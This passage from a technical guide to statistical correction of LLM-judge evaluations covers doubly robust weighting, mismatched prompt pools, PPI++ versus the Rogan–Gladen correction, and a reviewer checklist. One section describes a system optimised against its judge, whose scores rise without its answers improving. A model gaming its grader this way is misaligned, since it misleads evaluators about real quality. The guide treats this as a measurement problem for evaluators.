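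The method starts with a language model that rates each output while playing a *persona*, a person of a given age, gender and background. A second model learns to predict real ratings from the persona's rating, the rater's characteristics and the content. The estimate is the average prediction for the target population, plus a correction from the real ratings. A real rating gets more weight if its kind of rater and content is common in the target population, or if such raters often fail to finish. This is the doubly robust AIPW estimator again, but the tester has to estimate the weights.

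They tested it with deliberately mismatched raters and conversations, and with simulated drop-out. The table averages over many settings, and the intervals should have had 95% coverage:

| Data | Average error, PPI++ | Average error, doubly robust | Coverage, PPI++ | Coverage, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | 0.69 | 0.03 | 3% | 100% |
| PRISM (helpfulness, 1–100) | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0% | 93% |
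| DICES (harmfulness, 1–4) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1% | 86% |

On the two sets of real conversations, PPI++ had errors that were small in practical terms, about one point out of 100 on PRISM. But the intervals were also only about a point wide, which is why coverage was so poor. A tester who needs only a rough figure might accept that error, but not the claimed precision.

DICES is the more realistic test because the PRISM ratings came from GPT-5 rather than people. The weights were hard to estimate well. When the researchers estimated two probabilities separately and divided one by the other, coverage on DICES was 32%. Learning the combined weight directly raised it to 86%, still short of 95%. The method also assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations, which is doubtful if the records contain only age, gender and education.

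### A pool that does not match real use

If a tester labels a random sample of the pool, the estimate is unbiased for the pool. It can still be wrong about the deployed system, because the pool may consist of benchmark questions, or of last year's prompts from a small group of early users. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled samples won't reveal this error, since both come from the same pool.

People would pass the chatbot in the earlier example 74% of the time on English prompts and 66% of the time on other prompts. A pool split equally between the two gives an estimate of 70%. If 90% of real prompts are in English, the pass rate in use is 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 66% = 73.2%. The estimate can be too high or too low, and the only way to detect the bias is to compare the pool with logs of real use.

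If the tester knows the real shares, they can fix this by weighting the items. English items get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.2, and the tester applies these weights to the human scores and to both of the judge's averages. Drawing the pool from recent logs is usually better, since weights correct only for features that someone recorded.

Tigre and Souto distinguish having the wrong people in a sample from having the wrong responses for those people. Reweighting corrects only the first problem. If a chatbot's users come to expect more and reject answers they would have accepted a year ago, the tester has the second problem and needs new labels.

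A correct overall average can also hide errors for particular groups. Tigre and Souto cite a survey study in which a single PPI++ correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. To report a pass rate for one group of users, the tester should run the estimator on that group's answers, using human labels for a sample of them.

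### A system optimised against the judge

Developers often use a judge's scores as the reward in training, or have the system write several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Either practice may raise the system's scores without improving its answers.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example goes through such training, and people would still pass 70% of its answers. The judge now passes 98% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones, for an overall pass rate of 95.6%. ρ² falls from 0.375 to 0.03, so the judge saves almost no labels. The estimate is still unbiased if people label a fresh sample of the retrained chatbot's answers.

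Using old labels here would make the estimate much too high. On those labels, the judge's scores are only 2 points too high on average, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate would be 0.70 + 0.6 × (0.956 − 0.72) = 0.84. This would look like a 14-point gain, although training did not improve the model.

The labels also have to be ones the developer hasn't used to choose the system. If the team tries 20 versions of a system on the same 400 labelled questions and keeps the best, that version's score will be too high by chance, even with a perfect judge. Scoring the chosen version on a new random sample of labelled questions removes this error.

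### Checklist for reviewing a reported evaluation

Song and colleagues stress that the two main assumptions, comparable samples and a judge independent of the labels, are largely untestable from the data. A reviewer therefore has to ask how the study was done:

1. Is the headline figure a raw judge average or a corrected estimate? A corrected one should come with the estimator's name, λ, n, N and the human-only estimate. With the best λ, the correction should rarely exceed two human-only standard errors. If it does, suspect non-random labels or a change in the judge.
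2. What is the target? Look for a definition of whose verdict counts and which users or questions the result is about.
3. How did the labelled items get into the sample? Ask for the random procedure, the number of items sent out, the number returned, and a comparison of the two samples' make-up.
4. If some items had a higher chance of getting a label, did the analysis use weights? Ask for the largest weight, and whether any kind of item had no chance at all.
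5. When did the team settle the judge's model and prompt? If it was after they had seen the labels, look for cross-prediction or a separate tuning set.
6. Did the same judge score both samples, with the same prompt and the same information?
7. Do the labels come from the exact version of the system in the report? In a comparison, Fiedler says that sharing one set of labels between systems needs a justification.
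8. Who were the labellers, how often did they agree, and did an expert recheck any of their work?
9. Did the developer use this judge to train the system or to select its answers? If so, the labels must be newer than the system.
10. What does the interval cover? Fiedler asks authors to say whether it reflects the choice of questions, the choice of labelled items, repeated runs of the judge, or some combination.
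11. How much bias would overturn the conclusion? The chatbot's interval starts at 68.2%, so a release rule of 65% would survive a bias of 3 points but not one of 4. If the earlier answers leave room for a bias that large, the authors should weaken the claim.

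## Correcting by the judge's error rates instead

The control variate needs human labels for the exact system under test. For pass/fail verdicts, an older method, the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, can sometimes work without them. It estimates how often the judge is right on good answers and on bad ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

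The correction suits disease screening because a clinic may have no definitive diagnosis for anyone it screens, but can use the test's error rates from a separate study of patients whose condition was known. A tester with human labels for some of the system's own answers has more information than the clinic, and the correction doesn't use all of it.

### The formula and its variance

With q₁ and q₀ again standing for the judge's accuracy on good and on bad answers, its expected pass rate can be written as

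π = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

J, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Solving for θ and replacing π with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers gives

θ̂ = (F̄_N + q₀ − 1) / J.

For the chatbot's judge, J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected rate is (0.75 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.75. The correction leaves the rate unchanged only because this judge's false passes and false fails cancel at a pass rate of 75%.

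The formula contains three estimated numbers, and each adds noise. A small error in F̄_N moves the estimate by 1/J times as much, an error in q₀ by (1 − θ)/J times, and an error in q₁ by θ/J times. Squaring these factors and multiplying by the three variances gives the approximate variance

Var(θ̂) ≈ [π(1 − π)/N + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁] / J²,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the labelled sample, here 120 and 280. With θ at its estimate of 0.75, the three terms are 0.00002, 0.00011 and 0.00018, and dividing their sum by 0.36 gives 0.00086. The standard error is 0.029. Human labels alone give 0.0229 and the control variate 0.0183, so using the judge this way is worse than ignoring it. The 400 labels are worth about as much as 244 would be with no judge.

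Nearly all of that variance comes from the two error rates. If the tester knew them exactly, the standard error would be only 0.007.

### Why dividing by J inflates the noise

Fiedler shows that the correction has the same form as the control variate, with a different coefficient. When the error rates come from the labelled sample, the estimate equals

Ȳ + (1/J)(F̄_N − F̄).

For the chatbot this is 0.70 + 0.03/0.6 = 0.75, as before. The coefficient is 1.67, while the best one is 0.6. The correction treats the whole gap between the judge's two pass rates as a real difference in quality, then scales it up because a judge with J = 0.6 shrinks real differences to 60% of their size. But here the gap is due only to chance, so scaling it up amplifies the noise.

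With a very large pool, the best coefficient is ρ²/J. Using 1/J instead gives a variance equal to the control variate's variance divided by ρ². The table shows the effect for 400 labels, a true pass rate of 70% and a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers. Human labels alone give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

| Judge's accuracy | J | Standard error, control variate (points) | Standard error, Rogan–Gladen (points) |
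|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

As the judge gets worse, the control variate's coefficient shrinks towards zero, so the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen coefficient, by contrast, grows without limit.

The correction therefore beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. By the factor-two theorem, a judge no better than the system it grades can't reach that threshold, so for new frontier systems the correction may never beat human labels alone when the labels come from the system itself.

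### Intervals and conditions from Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues build their interval from the variance formula above, with an adjustment for small samples. They add one right and one wrong verdict to the labelled good answers, and the same to the bad ones, before computing the error rates. They make a similar addition to the judge's pass rate and cut off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. For the chatbot, this gives an interval of 0.69–0.81, which is 60% wider than the control variate's. In simulations with this judge's error rates, 200 labels and 1,000 unlabelled answers, coverage was close to 95% at every true pass rate, while intervals from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true pass rate.

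They also recommend choosing how many good and how many bad answers to label. A pilot with about ten of each gives rough error rates, and the ratio of bad to good should then be about

(1/F̄_N − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

For the chatbot this is 0.58, or 146 bad answers and 254 good ones. An equal split would give a standard error of 0.031, and the recommended split lowers it to 0.029. But a plain random sample, with 120 bad answers and 280 good ones, does just as well here. Choosing answers by their true quality also requires already knowing that quality, for example from an earlier evaluation.

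Lee and colleagues compared the correction's variance with that of the same number of human labels used alone, to see when the correction is worthwhile. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to have lower variance at even one pass rate. At 90% accuracy, the correction has lower variance for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. With the chatbot's judge, it doesn't have lower variance at any pass rate.

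Lee and colleagues then placed seven judges on this map, using human votes from Chatbot Arena on replies from the small model Alpaca-13B and its opponents. None of the seven fell in the favourable region, although they note that stronger judges came closer, with Claude Opus 4.6 among the closest. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini fell inside the region, so the task matters as much as the judge. These results are little evidence of whether the judges were worth using, because as control variates they would have helped at any ρ² clearly above zero.

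The extra noise can make rankings less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots with labels for 10% of the votes. Correcting Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts raised the share of trials that gave the correct order from 0% to 37%, but correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts lowered it from 86% to 46%. With labels for 40% of the votes, correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts raised the share from 61% to 75%.

The method extends to ratings with more than two levels, but the number of error rates grows quickly. A six-point scale has 30 error rates, and each level needs enough labelled examples to estimate its rates. The control variate still needs only one coefficient.

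### The comparison by efficiency

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the estimators by their variance in large samples. For pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best coefficient has the lowest variance, in line with the optimality theorem. They prove that plain PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last, with those two tied only if the judge is perfect. Otherwise, plain PPI's coefficient of 1 is always closer to the best one than Rogan–Gladen's 1/J is.

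Maximum likelihood also models the judge's errors, but it fits θ, q₁ and q₀ jointly to all the data and is as efficient as PPI++. Rogan–Gladen loses precision because it uses the human labels only to estimate the error rates. It ignores the direct evidence they give about the pass rate, which is that people passed 70% of a random sample.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 41 and 49 labelled votes. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these widths:

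| Estimator | Width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were so wide that they covered most of the possible range. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so even the best coefficient could have saved only about 2–22% of the labels. In simulations with 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because dividing by an uncertain J distorts the estimate's average as well as its spread.

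### Reusing old labels for a new system

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a different system, a case where efficiency is the wrong test. In the previous section, the new version of the chatbot had a true pass rate of 90% and a judge pass rate of 84%, and the control variate with old labels was almost 13 points too low. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.84 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.90, without any new labels.

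The control variate fails here because it closes only a fraction λJ, in this case 36%, of the gap between the old and new pass rates. Closing the whole gap requires λ = 1/J. Fiedler notes that any method that reuses labels in this way needs the same coefficient, so the noise it amplifies is unavoidable. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true pass rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while plain PPI and the other corrections they tried did not.

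Reusing the old labels gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the new version. Matching that precision with new labels would take 111 without the judge, or about 85 with the judge as a control variate. At $2 per label, avoiding those 85 labels saves about $170 per version, or about $8,800 a year for a team that tests a new version every week.

In exchange, the tester has to assume that q₁ and q₀ are the same for both systems, which may not be true. A stronger system's remaining mistakes may be subtler than the old one's, which would lower q₀, and a judge biased against long answers will have a lower q₁ for a wordier system. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers.

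If the error rates do change, the bias in large samples is

[θ × (change in q₁) − (1 − θ) × (change in q₀)] / J,

where θ is the new system's true pass rate and J comes from the old labels. Suppose the judge passes only 85% of the new version's good answers instead of 90%. The estimate is then 0.9 × 5/0.6 = 7.5 points too low, and the interval gives no sign of it.

### Do error rates carry over?

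Fiedler tested the assumption on two systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key took the place of human labels. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each system's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. One version of Rogan–Gladen estimated the judge's error rates from labels for Qwen's answers only and applied them to both systems. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two systems.

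The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |
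| Law | Mistral Large | 2.6 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | 1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 1.2 | 9.3 | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

In all eight cases, the correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. When two systems share one set of error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can never change which system comes out ahead. If the judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order, the correction enlarges the wrong system's lead. In biology, the 95% interval with Mistral Large ran from −49 to −19 points, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead.

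In biology, the judge's error rates differed widely between the two systems. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and J was 0.38 for one system and 0.09 for the other. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each system removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to 53 points. PPI++ correctly identified the better system but overstated its lead, probably because of an unlucky draw of labelled questions, since all the results for a subject rest on a single random split of its questions.

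Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but failing to find one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero with both judges, and the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

A check like this also requires the labels that sharing was meant to save. Suppose people label 100 of the new chatbot's answers, and about 90 are good and 10 bad. The standard error would be about 3 points for q₁ and about 14 for q₀, too large to rule out the five-point change that caused a bias of 7.5 points. Using the same 100 labels as a control variate sample would estimate the new pass rate with a standard error of 2.6 points, slightly better than with the reused labels, and without the assumption.

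### Bounds on the error rates

A tester may know a judge's error rates only roughly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this rough knowledge in a version of maximum likelihood that keeps each error rate within a range. By default, the range is a 75% Bayesian interval from the labelled sample. For the chatbot, it would be about 0.88–0.92 for q₁ and 0.65–0.74 for q₀.

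Ranges estimated from the same labels add no outside information. They only keep the fitted error rates plausible, and they introduce some bias if they exclude the true rates. The gains are therefore modest. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other unstratified methods. With separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

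Ranges from outside evidence could help much more, particularly with a yes-or-no decision. Shen and colleagues mention noisy hypothesis testing, which uses a judge's estimated error rates in a statistical test. Its simplest form moves the threshold onto the judge's scale, which avoids dividing by J. Suppose long experience shows that the judge's q₁ is never above 0.92 and its q₀ never below 0.65. If a system's true pass rate were 65%, the judge's pass rate for it would be at most 0.65 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 72%. The chatbot got 75%, with a standard error of 0.4 points, so it meets a 65% release rule without any new labels. If the bounds are wrong, the decision may be wrong too, and a few dozen labels for the new system are an inexpensive safeguard.

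### Which correction to use

The control variate is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the system's own answers. It is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect judge, and random labelling is enough to justify it. A comparison needs labelled answers from both systems, and the judge's error rates on one system should not be applied to the other.

Rogan–Gladen is worth using when new labels are impossible to get or would arrive too late. The error rates should come from the most similar system available, and the results should include how far the estimate would move if q₁ and q₀ each changed by five points. With a J of 0.5 and a pass rate of 90%, a five-point change in q₁ alone moves the estimate by nine points, so this correction is rarely worthwhile for judges with a lower J.

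Rogan–Gladen also works with a labelled set built from known good and known bad answers, such as half of each, as long as the judge's error rates on that set match its error rates on the system's real answers. The control variate would need weights to use such a set. For ratings on a scale with more than two levels, the control variate is simpler even when both methods would work.
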